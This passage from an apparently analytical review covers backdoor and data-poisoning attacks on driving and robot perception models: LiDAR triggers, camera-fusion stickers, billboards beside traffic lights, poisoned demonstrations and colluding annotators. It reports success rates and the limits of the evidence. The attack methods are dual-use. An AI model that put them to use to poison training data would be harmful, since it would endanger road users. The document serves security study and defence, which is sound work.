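Here n is the number of points across the plate, w is the plate's width, d is the distance to the car, and s depends on the sensor's resolution. The same rule applies to the plate's height, and a minimum keeps the simulated plate from disappearing at long range.

They inserted this simulated plate into KITTI's training set of 3,712 frames and falsified the bounding boxes, mostly by making them smaller. The physical test used newly recorded scans of a car with the real plate. With 15% of the frames poisoned (about 557), the success rate was 94% for VoxelNet and SECOND and 90% for PointPillars. For VoxelNet, it was 90% with about 371 poisoned frames and 70% with about 186.

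Chaturvedi and colleagues' versions of the two older attacks reached only 34–50%. The comparison puts the older attacks at a disadvantage, because the team replaced the original triggers with its own small sign. The attack by Zhang and colleagues relied on a large object, and it had worked at least as well in real scans when it used one.

The test probably also used fewer samples than the roughly 500 the researchers recorded, because many of the published success rates correspond to a whole number out of 49. For example, the 95.91% reported for a network that combines LiDAR with a camera is 47 out of 49. This also suggests that they counted successful attacks, although the paper defines success as the proportion by which the boxes shrink.

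If the rates are counts out of 49, the reflection model gained only two samples over training with random intensities, which gave 91.83%, or 45 out of 49. The material scores were not very accurate either. They ranked aluminium above copper and put paper last, but in the physical test copper reached 78%, paper signs 46–51% and aluminium only 37%. Titanium dioxide did perform best, and the real plate clearly worked, but the evidence that it worked because of the reflection model is much weaker.

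Shrinking a car's bounding box is less dangerous than making the detector miss the car entirely, because the detector still reports a car. The researchers also tested an attack that makes cars disappear from the detector's output, and it had a 95% success rate against VoxelNet.

### Sixteen frames with correct labels

*MIRAGE*, published in June 2026, describes an attack that leaves all the bounding boxes correct. The attacker adds the trigger to cars that are labelled as cars, so the detector learns to associate the trigger with cars. The detector is then meant to report a car when a pedestrian or cyclist carries the trigger. Whether an outsider could get such an object recorded beside enough cars is a separate question.

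Parsons and Li assume that the attacker cannot inspect the developer's detector, so they trained a substitute, 3DSSD, first on nuScenes and then on KITTI cars. 3DSSD processes individual points instead of sorting them into cells, which makes it easier to calculate how moving a point would change the output. They started with 250 random points in a ball two metres across and moved them until 3DSSD detected a car there with high confidence. The cars used to train 3DSSD came from the same dataset as the developer's training data, which probably helped the trigger transfer.

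They then added the trigger to 16 of 3,260 KITTI training frames (0.5%) and fine-tuned an already trained PointPillars model on the set. Each frame appeared about 40 times during fine-tuning. In tests on 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists with the trigger, the model reported a car in place of 63% of the pedestrians and 83% of the cyclists. It missed most of the others entirely, so it correctly detected almost none of the 200.

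A ball of random points, used in the same way for both poisoning and testing, caused 42% of objects to be detected as cars and the other 58% to go undetected. Optimising the trigger therefore made the intended error more common but did not increase the total number of errors.

Both models in this comparison were trained on poisoned data, so it doesn't show that the poisoning caused the errors. An unpoisoned PointPillars model, which wasn't tested, might well fail on the same trigger. The trigger adds 1,000 points around a pedestrian (250 points, each repeated four times) and was optimised to look like a car to a detector with no backdoor. Tests at other poisoning rates also suggest that the trigger itself causes many of the errors. Raising the rate from 0.5% to 12%, or about 391 frames, increased misclassification only from 73% to 83%, and the share of pedestrians that the model missed or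 labelled as cars was high at almost every rate. The result with 16 frames is therefore weak evidence that so few can plant a backdoor.

The 73% also includes any car reported within three metres of the trigger with a confidence score of at least 0.1, and many systems would ignore detections near that threshold. Clean accuracy fell by 6.1 points, from 63.6 to 57.5, which a developer might notice. Parsons and Li attribute the drop to the fine-tuning, not the poison, because the model with the random ball lost even more accuracy. That is plausible, but a model fine-tuned on clean data alone would have been a better comparison.

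The attack transferred poorly to SECOND, even with a larger trigger, 10% of the frames poisoned and looser criteria for success. The optimised trigger made SECOND label 47.5% of the pedestrians and cyclists as cars, compared with 56.5% for random points. When only cars detected with a confidence of at least 0.5 counted, the optimised trigger did better, at 25.5% against 8%. The authors suggest that SECOND is harder to fool because it preserves height, whereas PointPillars flattens a dense blob into a few strongly filled cells. Each result comes from a single training run.

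They tested no defences. They argue that filters which remove unusual points would work poorly because distant pedestrians and cyclists also return few points, so aggressive filtering would remove those people from the data too.

Parsons and Li leave open whether the attack is practical in the physical world. They inserted every trigger digitally, with the same number of points at every distance, which a real object could not produce. They illustrate a device small enough for a bicycle rack, but it is only about 40 cm across and is meant to hide the cyclist from the detector. Triggers rarely caused misclassification as a car until they were about two metres across, and a pedestrian carrying an object that size would be conspicuous.

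### Simulated objects and real ones

The table separates tests on simulated triggers from tests in which a real sensor scanned a real object. All the training triggers were simulated.

| Study and detector | Poisoned frames | Poisoning rate | False labels | Trigger in the test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, PIXOR | About 65 | 2% | Yes | Simulated ball | Over 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues, PIXOR | About 519 | 14% | Yes | Simulated ball | 92% |
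| Zhang and colleagues, PIXOR | About 519 | 14% | Yes | Real bag or ball | 96–97% |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues, VoxelNet | About 186 | 5% | Yes | Real plate | 70% |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues, VoxelNet | About 557 | 15% | Yes | Real plate | 94% |
| Parsons and Li, PointPillars | 16 | 0.5% | No | Simulated points | 73% |
| Parsons and Li, SECOND | 326 | 10% | No | Simulated points | 47.5% |

The real objects worked about as well as the simulated ones, so a detector can learn a trigger from simulated data and respond to it in real scans. That helps an attacker who can edit a dataset. The result is much weaker evidence about an attacker who can only put objects in front of recording vehicles, because the poisoned scans would be fewer, messier and outside the attacker's control.

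None of these studies poisoned a larger dataset. In the nuScenes training set of 28,130 samples, the same poisoning rates would amount to about 140 samples at 0.5%, 1,400 at 5% and 4,200 at 15%. Like the camera studies, the LiDAR studies never added clean data while keeping the number of poisoned samples fixed, so they cannot show whether the numbers used on KITTI would also be enough for nuScenes.

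### A sticker that affects only the camera

Many vehicles combine LiDAR with cameras, so one sensor might correct the other. Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *BadFusion* by putting triggers in the camera images and leaving the LiDAR data unchanged.

The experiments targeted three fusion networks: MVX-Net, Focals Conv-F and EPNet. These networks project each LiDAR point onto the camera image and attach the image features found there to the point. Most pixels have no LiDAR point on them, so much of a small trigger sticker never reaches the final detector. Of the 225 pixels in a 15-by-15 trigger, typically only 25 to 35 remained, and these differed between scenes, so the detector received only inconsistent fragments of a detailed pattern.

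This gave some protection against older camera attacks, which succeeded only 5–8% of the time on Focals Conv-F. The researchers got around it with a single-colour trigger, which looked the same whichever pixels survived, and placed it where many LiDAR points hit the car. They also reduced the labelled boxes by 75%.

At a poisoning rate of 15%, the success rate was 95% on MVX-Net, 91% on Focals Conv-F and 92% on EPNet. Clean accuracy fell by about five points on MVX-Net but not on the other two. In a separate test on MVX-Net, moving the labelled boxes made 90–95% of the triggered cars disappear. Adding noise to the images, compressing them or regularising the model heavily left the success rate for shrinking boxes at 93–95%.

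The number of poisoned samples is uncertain because the 15% poisoning rate could refer to frames or to individual cars. If it refers to frames, the attack altered about 557 of those in KITTI's training set. But the paper's appendix equates an extra 5% with 800 samples, far more than 5% of the frames, so the rate may refer to cars, in which case the attack altered about 2,400.

Chaturvedi and colleagues inserted all the stickers digitally, and real ones might work less well. A less uniform design, with a few pixels of other colours, already reduced the attack's success rate to 80%.

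### When a second sensor helps

Zhang and colleagues proposed sensor fusion as a defence against their rooftop objects. *BadFusion* is good evidence against relying on fusion when one network processes both sensors. In that design, a second sensor protects much better against a broken camera than against false training data, because the network learns from its training labels how much weight to give each sensor. If the labels are wrong whenever a sticker appears, the network can reduce its training error by relying on the sticker, even though the LiDAR shows an ordinary car.

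Poisoned LiDAR data alone can also fool a fusion model. In *MOBA*, a trigger added only to the LiDAR data during training shrank bounding boxes in MVX-Net about as well as in the LiDAR-only networks. The attack was less successful at making cars disappear, working 58% of the time on MVX-Net and 95% on VoxelNet, the network MVX-Net is based on. The camera may have helped MVX-Net detect some cars, but one comparison between two networks is weak evidence.

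Separate detectors offer better protection. Suppose a poisoned LiDAR detector misses 95% of the cars with a trigger, while a camera detector with no backdoor misses 5%. If their errors are independent, both miss about 5% of these cars. A vehicle that brakes for anything either detector reports would then avoid most of the misses caused by the backdoor. But a backdoor in either detector could make the vehicle brake for an object that isn't there.

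This protection depends on the two detectors having different training data as well as different sensors. Developers often train the camera and LiDAR detectors on the same set of 3D boxes. Both sensors can see a cargo bag on a car's roof, so if someone deletes the boxes around cars carrying one, both detectors could learn to ignore those cars. An ordinary object on a roof would therefore be more of a threat to such a system than a trigger that only one sensor can detect.

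The fusion networks in these tests date from 2019 to 2022, and a limited search of preprints in December 2026 found no backdoor experiments on newer designs. EPNet blends the pixel at each LiDAR point with neighbouring pixels to use more of the image, and two of the three older camera attacks that failed on Focals Conv-F succeeded on EPNet more than 90% of the time. Newer designs may therefore not be safer, since those that use even more of the image may lose the accidental protection that sparse LiDAR points gave earlier ones.

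## Triggers placed in the physical world and recorded by vehicles and robots

An outsider may get an altered scene into a carmaker's training data, with truthful labels, by changing a place that its cars will pass. In a 2020 simulation, this made a traffic-light classifier misread lights beside billboards. Nobody appears to have published a trial with real vehicles. Researchers have often put real objects in front of real cameras, but mostly to activate backdoors they had planted by editing the data.

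### What truthful labels can teach

Suppose somebody ties red balloons to several stop signs. Annotators still label each sign "stop sign", so the model doesn't learn from these recordings to ignore stop signs or call them something else. But it may learn to treat a balloon as extra evidence of a stop sign, and the attacker could then cause a false detection by tying a balloon to a different sign. Making the model miss an object is harder. With correct labels, the Align attack did this only in digital images.

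The model also learns the association only weakly if it can already classify the sign confidently without it. With the usual loss, a training sample changes a classifier in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already assigns to the correct class. If the model assigns 99% to the stop sign, this factor is 0.01, and it learns little from the balloon. If it assigns only 65%, the factor is 0.35, which is 35 times as large. Roadside objects should therefore be a greater threat to a model that performs poorly in a new place than to one that already works well there.

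### Billboards beside traffic lights

In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) studied a model whose accuracy dropped in a new town. They used the driving simulator CARLA to train a network to tell whether a traffic light was red, yellow or green. The network was 99.57% accurate in the first town, which had 24 lights, but only 65.51% accurate in a second town with 37 lights, so the developer had to retrain it there.

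The attacker in this scenario controls electronic billboards beside some of the second town's traffic lights. While the developer's car collects data, each billboard shows a dog when the light is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. A person labels every light correctly. After the retraining, the attacker swaps the pictures so each appears with a different colour.

The car recorded 60 times a second and saved images only within 35 metres of a light. This produced 37,200 images, or about 1,000 per light. The image counts below are estimates based on an equal number of images per light.

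| Lights with billboards during training | Approximate poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Accuracy at those lights after the swap | Accuracy at all lights after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | 8% | 77% | 85% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 14% | 69% | 75% |
| 9 | 9,000 | 24% | 64% | 73% |
| 18 | 18,000 | 49% | 62% | 63% |
| 37 | 37,200 | 100% | 33.89% | 33.89% |

A network retrained without any billboards was still 98.25% accurate when billboards stood beside the lights, so the errors came from the poisoned training rather than from the pictures themselves. Many physical trials do not include this comparison.

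The false association also worked at lights that had no billboard during training, as the last column shows. With all 37 lights affected, accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing among three colours. A network that relied only on the billboards would have been wrong every time, because every picture had changed its colour, so this network was still using the lights to some extent.

The attack did not depend on exact billboard positions or particular pictures. When Patel and colleagues moved the billboards by a few metres for the test, accuracy at all lights was 84% with three poisoned lights and 35% with 37, almost the same as with the billboards in their original positions. Other sets of pictures worked about as well. Retraining only part of the network gave limited protection. With 18 poisoned lights, accuracy at those lights was 74% when the developer retrained 21% of the network's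 parameters and 62% when all of them were retrained.

### How far the simulation carries over

The billboards had to change in step with the lights. A fixed poster would appear with all three colours, so the network would not learn to associate it with any one of them. This requirement is specific to traffic lights, because a fixed object beside a stop sign would always appear with the same label.

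The attacker also had an unusually large share of the data. Even the smallest attack poisoned about 8% of the retraining set, because the developer retrained on data from one small town. The same three lights would make up only 0.03% of a collection covering 10,000 lights, and the simulation did not test whether 3,000 images would still be enough at that share.

The network was a ResNet-18 with about 11 million parameters, and it sorted whole camera images into three classes. A system that first located the lamp and then classified only that part of the image would exclude most of the billboard. Patel and colleagues tested no other network, and they did not report how accurately the poisoned one classified lights in images without billboards. If it did poorly on those images, an ordinary accuracy test would expose the problem.

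The result is good evidence that correct labels do not prevent poisoning when a developer retrains a model on recordings from a small area that an attacker can alter. It is much weaker evidence about a model trained on recordings from a whole continent.

### Early trials with real objects

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, put photographs of real triggers into the training data. Poisoning a dataset through objects placed by the road includes this step, but most later studies skip it. They took 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers with and without seven everyday items, including sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and earrings. They then trained face-recognition networks on a mix of pictures in which anyone wearing the trigger was labelled as someone else.

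The attacks needed a poisoning rate of 15–25%, or roughly 75 to 140 poisoned photographs alongside 428 clean ones. At 25%, attacks using six of the seven items succeeded at least 98% of the time on one network and at least 81% on two others. Attacks using earrings succeeded only 58–85% of the time, because the networks relied mostly on the middle of the face. When the researchers moved sunglasses off the face, the success rate fell from 99% to 81%. A trigger beside a road might have a similar weakness if a detector relies mostly on the sign itself. Blurring, compression and image noise had little effect on the larger triggers.

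These networks learned from real objects in ordinary photographs, but the names attached to the photographs were false. The study therefore supports the claim that a network can learn a trigger from a photographed object, but not that an attacker could poison a dataset just by placing objects by the road. Wenger and colleagues also found that networks trained on digitally inserted sunglasses and bandanas responded to real ones about as well, which may explain why later researchers seldom photographed their training triggers.

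In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) used two traffic cones, one upright and one lying down, as the trigger in an attack on lane-detection models. They digitally inserted the cones into 20 to 100 of 3,626 training images (0.6–2.8%) and redrew the lane boundaries. With 20 poisoned images, the cones turned the predicted direction by 16–25° on average, depending on the model, compared with 1–3° for clean models. With 100 poisoned images, the change in direction was only slightly larger.

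Han and colleagues then placed real cones in front of two vehicles. Their pictures show the models detecting the wrong lanes at several distances, and one small unmanned vehicle turned the wrong way and hit roadside trees. These tests show that the attack can work, but Han and colleagues gave no success rates for them. A second version of the attack kept the labels consistent with what a reviewer would see, but it required hidden changes to the image files, so an attacker could not carry it out just by placing objects on the road.

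*Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) has the same restriction. Its attack uses no trigger, keeps every label correct, and aims to make a model misclassify a particular real object. It succeeded 54.92% of the time when the background and lighting varied, but the attacker had to make tiny changes to the pixels of the training images.

### How distance, angle and light change success

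Early researchers disagreed about how well physical triggers work in real conditions. *Dangerous Cloak* (2022) tested natural objects in 19 real videos, about 11,800 frames, and described the backdoor as exceptionally robust to distance, angle and lighting. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) argued that existing attacks on detectors worked well only digitally, and varied the trigger's size during training to simulate different distances.

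Han's cones were an unreliable trigger. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, rebuilt the attack and tested it on digitally altered images. They measured success as the share of the attacker's false lane points that the model reproduced to within 20 pixels. On one model, success fell from 94% to 64% when the viewpoint changed, to 55% when the cones moved and to 51% in simulated sunlight. Attacks that had evidently failed still scored about 53% on this measure, so at 55% and 51% the backdoor had practically stopped working.

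Their own trigger was an irregular patch of mud-coloured pixels that varied in shape and position during training. They tested a poisoned model on a small robot with a camera, driving at 1 km/h along an indoor track. With mud-pattern stickers on the track, the robot left its lane in 95% of runs with a level camera, 90% with the camera tilted down by 30° and 90% in brighter light. With a smeared lens instead of stickers, the rates under the same three conditions were 85%, 85% and 75%. On a clean track, the robot left its lane in 5–10% of runs.

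Each of those figures comes from 20 runs, so the difference between 95% and 90% is a single run. Zhang and colleagues did not test an unpoisoned model with the stickers or the dirty lens, so some of the failures, especially those with the lens, may have had nothing to do with poisoning.

Distance limits any trigger that a camera must resolve. *FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested marks on road signs that appear only under ultraviolet light. In 104 real images taken from 5 metres, the attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time on two detectors and two vision-language models. Success fell sharply beyond 20 metres, where the sign was too small in the image. Yuan and colleagues point out that a car usually acts on a sign only after getting close enough to recognise it, so the loss at long range may not matter much. The tests assume an attacker who controls the whole training process,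 so they measure how reliable the trigger is, not whether an outsider could plant it.

| Test | Easier conditions | Harder conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Han's cones, retested by Zhang and colleagues | 94% | 51–64% (moved, new viewpoint or sunlight) |
| Mud stickers, Zhang and colleagues | 95% | 90% (tilted camera or brighter light) |
| Marked signs, Yuan and colleagues | At least 94% at 5 metres | Sharp fall beyond 20 metres |
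| Person under an umbrella, *CIS-BA* | Almost 100% | About 5% lower (extreme angles, longer distances) |

A trigger that works well digitally may fail on a real object. Dunnett and colleagues trained four detectors to miss signs with a blue square by deleting those signs' bounding boxes from the training data. With the square in a fixed position, DINO's attack success rate fell from 94% in digital tests to 70% in photographs of real signs. The rate fell from 65% to 36% for YOLOv5 and from 59% to 15% for a third detector. For the fourth, Faster R-CNN, it was below 5% in both tests.

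Triggers seem to work more reliably when the training examples are varied. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector with a small patch always in the top-left corner of the image. When they tried the patch in 144 positions across the image, it worked only about 4% of the time on average. Changing its size also weakened the attack. The attack worked better when they trained with pictures of a real mug at several sizes, positions and viewing angles.

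This could favour an attacker who places a trigger by the roadside. A passing car records it from many distances and angles, and different cars pass in different weather. The attacker gets the necessary variety without extra effort, but cannot control how many of the recordings the developer keeps.

### Estimating how many samples one object would add

The number of poisoned samples from a roadside object is roughly

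samples = passes by the object × frames kept per pass × chance of selection for training

Carmakers publish little about how they choose frames, so the following figures are assumptions. Suppose an odd object stands beside a stop sign for 30 days and 500 of a carmaker's customers drive past each day, which makes 15,000 passes. The cars save a clip only after certain events, and one pass in 1,000 happens to include one. The object is in view for four seconds and the carmaker keeps two frames per second, so each clip yields eight useful frames, or 0.008 per pass on average. If a tenth of these frames enter the training set, the attacker gains

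15,000 × 0.008 × 0.1 = 12 samples

The 12 frames would make up 0.00012% of a training set of ten million frames. They would also be less useful than 12 separate photographs, because all the uploaded frames come from 15 clips and neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

| Situation | Passes | Frames kept per pass | Chance of selection | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer cars, as above | 15,000 | 0.008 | 10% | 12 |
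| Developer keeps every unusual scene | 15,000 | 0.008 | 100% | 120 |
| Developer keeps one frame per place | 15,000 | 0.008 | 0.8% | 1 |
| Similar objects at 100 places | 1,500,000 | 0.008 | 10% | 1,200 |
| Developer's own cars, recording continuously | 60 | 8 | 10% | 48 |

**Selecting rare scenes** raises the estimate, because developers have good reason to look for scenes their model has seldom seen, such as a strange object beside a sign. But people are also more likely to inspect frames that the software flags as unusual. An ordinary object would attract less attention, but correctly labelled recordings of the same object elsewhere would weaken its association with the sign.

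Removing duplicates lowers the number of frames that show the altered place, possibly to one. BMW's use of GPS position to avoid recording the same place repeatedly would do this, as would software that discards similar-looking images. This is probably the cheapest protection against a single altered street corner, and developers have other reasons to want it.

Automatic labelling, in which a model draws the boxes instead of a person, can help or hinder the attacker. Because it costs less than human labelling, a developer may train on a much larger share of the recordings, which could bring in more poisoned frames but also adds clean frames that make the poisoned share smaller. If the object causes the labelling model to mislabel the frame, the attack becomes a dirty-label one without a dishonest annotator. A labelling model that uses the whole clip or a second sensor may avoid the mistake.

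A developer who balances data across many cities will take few frames from any one street corner, which hinders an attacker with only one object. Balancing does not help much against a mass-produced item that appears in hundreds of places. In the example, the attacker needed similar objects at 100 places to get 1,200 samples, which is a lot of work for one person and rather conspicuous.

None of the published experiments gives a reliable threshold to compare with these numbers. Han's attack worked with 20 images, but their labels were false. The LiDAR attack in *MIRAGE* used 16 frames with correct labels, but its object existed only in software. The closest match in method is the smallest attack by Patel and colleagues, which used about 3,000 images. On these assumptions, a single object beside a road would yield far fewer images than that from a large customer fleet.

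A local fleet is more exposed. If 20 delivery robots each passed one corner five times a day, they would make 3,000 passes in 30 days. If the operator kept one frame per pass and selected a tenth of those for training, the attacker would gain 300 samples in a much smaller training set.

### Poisoned demonstrations for robots

Many robots learn from recordings of a person or another program doing the task. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to choose the action the demonstrator chose in each situation, so the action serves as the label. An attacker can leave every action unchanged and alter only what the robot sees.

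Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, tested a visual trigger in a simple car-racing game. They added a small red square to some of the frames in which the demonstrator pressed the accelerator. Poisoning 5% of those frames, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, made the trained network accelerate on about 96% of frames with the square, compared with 31% for an unpoisoned network. The average game score without the trigger was practically unchanged, at 839 compared with 841, so ordinary test drives would not have revealed the backdoor. A less conspicuous patch of random noise worked about 80% of the time.

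The trigger's effect depended heavily on its timing. With the red square allowed in only 100 frames per drive, random timing reduced the average score from 833 to 795. Showing it only when the network's confidence in some other action was very high reduced the score to about −4,700. An unwanted burst of acceleration did little harm on a straight road, but on a bend it could push the car into situations that the demonstrations had never covered. With an object fixed beside a road, an attacker could control the timing only by choosing where to place it.

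The experiment's conditions were far from those a physical robot would face. The images were only 96 pixels wide, and the square always occupied the same corner, while a real object moves across the picture as the robot approaches. Kalra and colleagues also tested only digital triggers. But as with the billboards, the network learns to rely on something that happened to accompany a correct action.

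In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) list backdoors as a threat to robots' perception, planning and physical actions. They argue that an error in perception can spread to all later stages. A robot trained by behavioural cloning may have no separate stage at which to catch such an error, since one network turns the image directly into an action.

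Kalra and colleagues suggest that poisoning is becoming easier as large robot datasets such as Open X-Embodiment and DROID become public. However, being able to download a dataset does not let a stranger change the copy that others use. The risk depends more on who can contribute recordings and who checks them, which nobody appears to have measured for robot datasets as Carlini and colleagues did for web images. A dishonest contributor would have far more control than somebody who leaves an object beside a road, because they could choose the scene, the demonstrator's actions and the number of recordings.

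## Experiments on malicious annotators and altered labels

Annotators choose the class name and box for each recording from a car, though they cannot choose what the car records. In experiments, false labels alone have been enough to plant backdoors in image classifiers and detectors, in one case with only 50 false labels in a set of 50,000. Whether dishonest annotators could get enough false labels into a real dataset depends heavily on how the developer assigns the work.

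### From raw images to finished labels

Suppose a carmaker has 100,000 street images to label. An existing model often draws draft boxes first. A platform then assigns each image to one or more workers, who correct the drafts. It also mixes in test images whose answers the carmaker already knows, and drops workers who fail too many. If several people labelled the same image, software merges their answers, most simply by majority vote. A reviewer checks some or all of the results, and the contractor sends back a file of labels.

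One dishonest worker can mislabel only the images the platform assigns to them, and is outvoted whenever two honest people label the same image. A colluding group decides the label of any image for which it supplies most of the labels. The group may be one person with many accounts, a kind of fraud that the survey *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes. A compromised contractor can change any label after the vote, and may also run the test questions and the review. It could alter the images too, if the developer trains on the files the contractor returns instead of the developer's own copies.

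Malicious labeling is easier to hide when workers correct boxes drafted by a model. If the model has missed a pedestrian, a dishonest worker only has to leave the mistake uncorrected, which looks like ordinary inattention.

### How many images a colluding group controls

Suppose that a share *p* of the workers collude and the platform gives each image to three workers at random. The colluders win the vote if they supply two or three of the labels, which happens with probability

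3p²(1 − p) + p³

If 5% of workers collude, this is 0.725%, or 725 images in 100,000. The table gives the number for other cases.

| Share of workers colluding | One label per image | Three labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 30 | 1 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 725 | 116 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 10,400 | 5,800 |

Most of those images would be useless for a backdoor, because the attacker needs false labels on images that show the trigger. The umbrella attack in *CIS-BA* falsified labels in 1,779 of COCO's 118,287 training images, and its success levelled off at about 1,065 altered images. If three randomly assigned annotators voted on each image, colluders who make up 5% of the workforce would win the vote on about 13 of the 1,779. To win on 1,065, they would have to make up about 57% of the workforce. With only one annotator per image, colluders at 5% would control the labels on about 89.

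Random assignment provides most of this protection. If workers can pick their own tasks, colluders can choose the same images. To have two colluders label each of the 1,779 umbrella images, the group would need to supply 3,558 labels, or 1% of the roughly 355,000 needed for the whole dataset. It could then control every image with the trigger by doing 1% of the work, if it could find those images. Something similar could happen even when workers can't choose tasks, if a contractor gives all the images from one city to one small team.

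If colluding annotators can choose which images they label, collecting three labels per image can even be worse than collecting one. In the example with 100,000 images, colluders who supply 5% of the 300,000 labels, or 15,000, can put two on each of 7,500 images and outvote the third annotator. Under single labelling, they would control the labels of only 5,000 images.

### Backdoors planted through labels alone

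Random labeling errors do limited damage. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) gave random wrong labels to 5–20% of 8,000 small training images. The accuracy of three simple classifiers fell by at most about 7 percentage points, and one lost less than a point. An attacker who chooses which labels to change can do much more damage with fewer changes.

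Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Clean-image Backdoor*, were the first to plant a backdoor without altering any images. They attacked multi-label models, which list everything in a picture, and used a combination of ordinary objects as the trigger. In COCO, they took the images that contained a person, a car and a traffic light, about 1,200 images or 1.5% of the training set, and deleted "traffic light" from the labels. Two models trained on the altered labels missed 89% and 96% of the traffic lights that a clean model had found in such scenes. Mean average precision fell by half a point or less.

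Short combinations worked better than long ones. If the trigger is five objects, many images contain four of them with correct labels, and the model learns the right answer from those images.

The attack lowers the overall score only slightly, but it lowers the score for the attacked class much more. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2026), Xu, Yang and colleagues re-ran the attack on two versions of PASCAL VOC with 5% of the images poisoned. The attacked class scored about 20 points lower than under their own, subtler attack. A carmaker that checks each class separately would probably notice the drop, especially for traffic lights, which usually have people and cars nearby.

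Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, removed the need for the trigger to be in the training images at all. Their attacker first trains a private model on ordinary poisoned data, with the trigger pasted into the pictures. The attacker then searches for false labels on the clean pictures that would change a model's parameters in nearly the same way. At each step, the quantity to reduce is

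‖θ_poison − θ_label‖² / ‖θ_poison − θ_start‖²

where θ_start is the model before the step, θ_poison is the model after a step on the poisoned pictures, and θ_label is the model after a step on clean pictures with altered labels. If this reached zero at every step, the labels alone would reproduce the backdoored model exactly.

Jha and colleagues tested three triggers on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, trying to make a model misclassify trucks:

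| False labels | Poisoning rate | Success, faint wave pattern | Success, corner patches | Success, three altered pixels | Clean accuracy, wave pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.4% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% | 92.3% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% | 92.1% |
| 500 | 1% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% | 91.7% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% | 90.7% |

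The weak result for three pixels suggests that a model cannot learn every trigger from false labels alone. The success rate also varied by network. With 1,000 false labels and the wave pattern, it was 81% on a second network and 48% on a third.

These are final labels, placed directly in the training set. Jha and colleagues present colluding crowd workers as a motive for the attack, but did not test whether the altered labels would survive a vote among workers. Colluders who make up 5% of a randomly assigned workforce would win the vote on about 360 of the 50,000 images, and those images would be random. In the experiments, flipping labels on randomly chosen images worked far less well than flipping the ones the search had selected.

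Rong, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, looked instead for a feature that some training images already share. In their example, someone relabels every photograph taken on a cloudy day, and the model learns to use the clouds to choose a label. If 5% of the training images have the feature, roughly 5% of the developer's test images should too, and the model will get most of them wrong. A stronger attack therefore causes a larger visible loss of accuracy, at least if the attacker did not label the test set as well.

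Xu and colleagues largely overcame this limit by training a generator network to find features that are rare, easy to learn and unrelated to the class. Their attack succeeded 98.5% of the time with 50 false labels in CIFAR-10, or 0.1% of the labels. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, it succeeded only 46% of the time with 0.1% of the labels altered, and 92% of the time with 0.5% altered.

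They also tested an annotator who sees only a tenth of the data. The success rate was 90% on CIFAR-10 and 68% on CIFAR-100, compared with 20% and 1% for the method of Jha and colleagues. This is the best evidence that one annotator could plant a backdoor in a dataset with one label per image. If the developer collected three labels per image from randomly assigned annotators, colluders would have to make up about 20% of the workforce to control a tenth of the images.

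Xu and colleagues describe the earlier method as very sensitive to the victim's network, but Jha and colleagues reported 98% success with 1,500 labels designed for one network and used on another. Their findings differ partly because Jha and colleagues mostly attacked a single class, while Xu and colleagues attacked all of them, which is harder.

The attack by Xu and colleagues is hard to activate against a car, because the attacker runs each test picture through the generator and cannot do the same to a physical street. The umbrella attack in *CIS-BA* does not have this problem.

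### Shrunken boxes and altered masks

A box can be false without looking wrong. In Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues (2025), in *ShrinkBox*, the target is a driver-assistance system that estimates how far away a car is from the size of its box. They fitted the relation

d = k/h + c

to KITTI, where d is the distance, h is the height of the box, and k and c are constants. They then shrank each poisoned box just enough to make the car seem 5 metres further away. If c is zero, a car at 20 metres needs a box 20% shorter and narrower, and a car at 50 metres needs only 9%. The altered boxes would overlap the true ones with an IoU of 0.64 and 0.83, so a check that used the common threshold of 0.5 would pass both.

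With 4% of the 14,800 eligible car boxes altered, or about 590, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on the YOLOv9m detector. The average distance error for cars with the trigger rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres. Larger versions of the detectors were easier to attack. With 1% of the boxes altered, or about 150, the attack succeeded 87% of the time on a medium-sized YOLOv10 and 31% of the time on the smallest.

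These figures overstate what an annotator could do, because Shahzad and colleagues also pasted a conspicuous patch onto every poisoned car. An annotator who can edit only boxes would need a trigger that already appears in the recordings. Nobody seems to have tried this, for example by shrinking the boxes of cars with a roof rack.

Most segmentation attacks, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, also require changes to the images. The attack in *ConSeg* (2025), for example, cuts an object out of one picture and pastes it into another, along with its mask. A contractor could do this only if the developer trained on the contractor's copies of the images. Xu and colleagues attacked a segmentation model by changing only the labels. Poisoning 1% of the labels shrank the gap between the model's output and the attacker's target by three-quarters, but they gave no success rate, so it is unclear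 how many objects the model would have mislabelled.

### Are false labels a realistic assumption?

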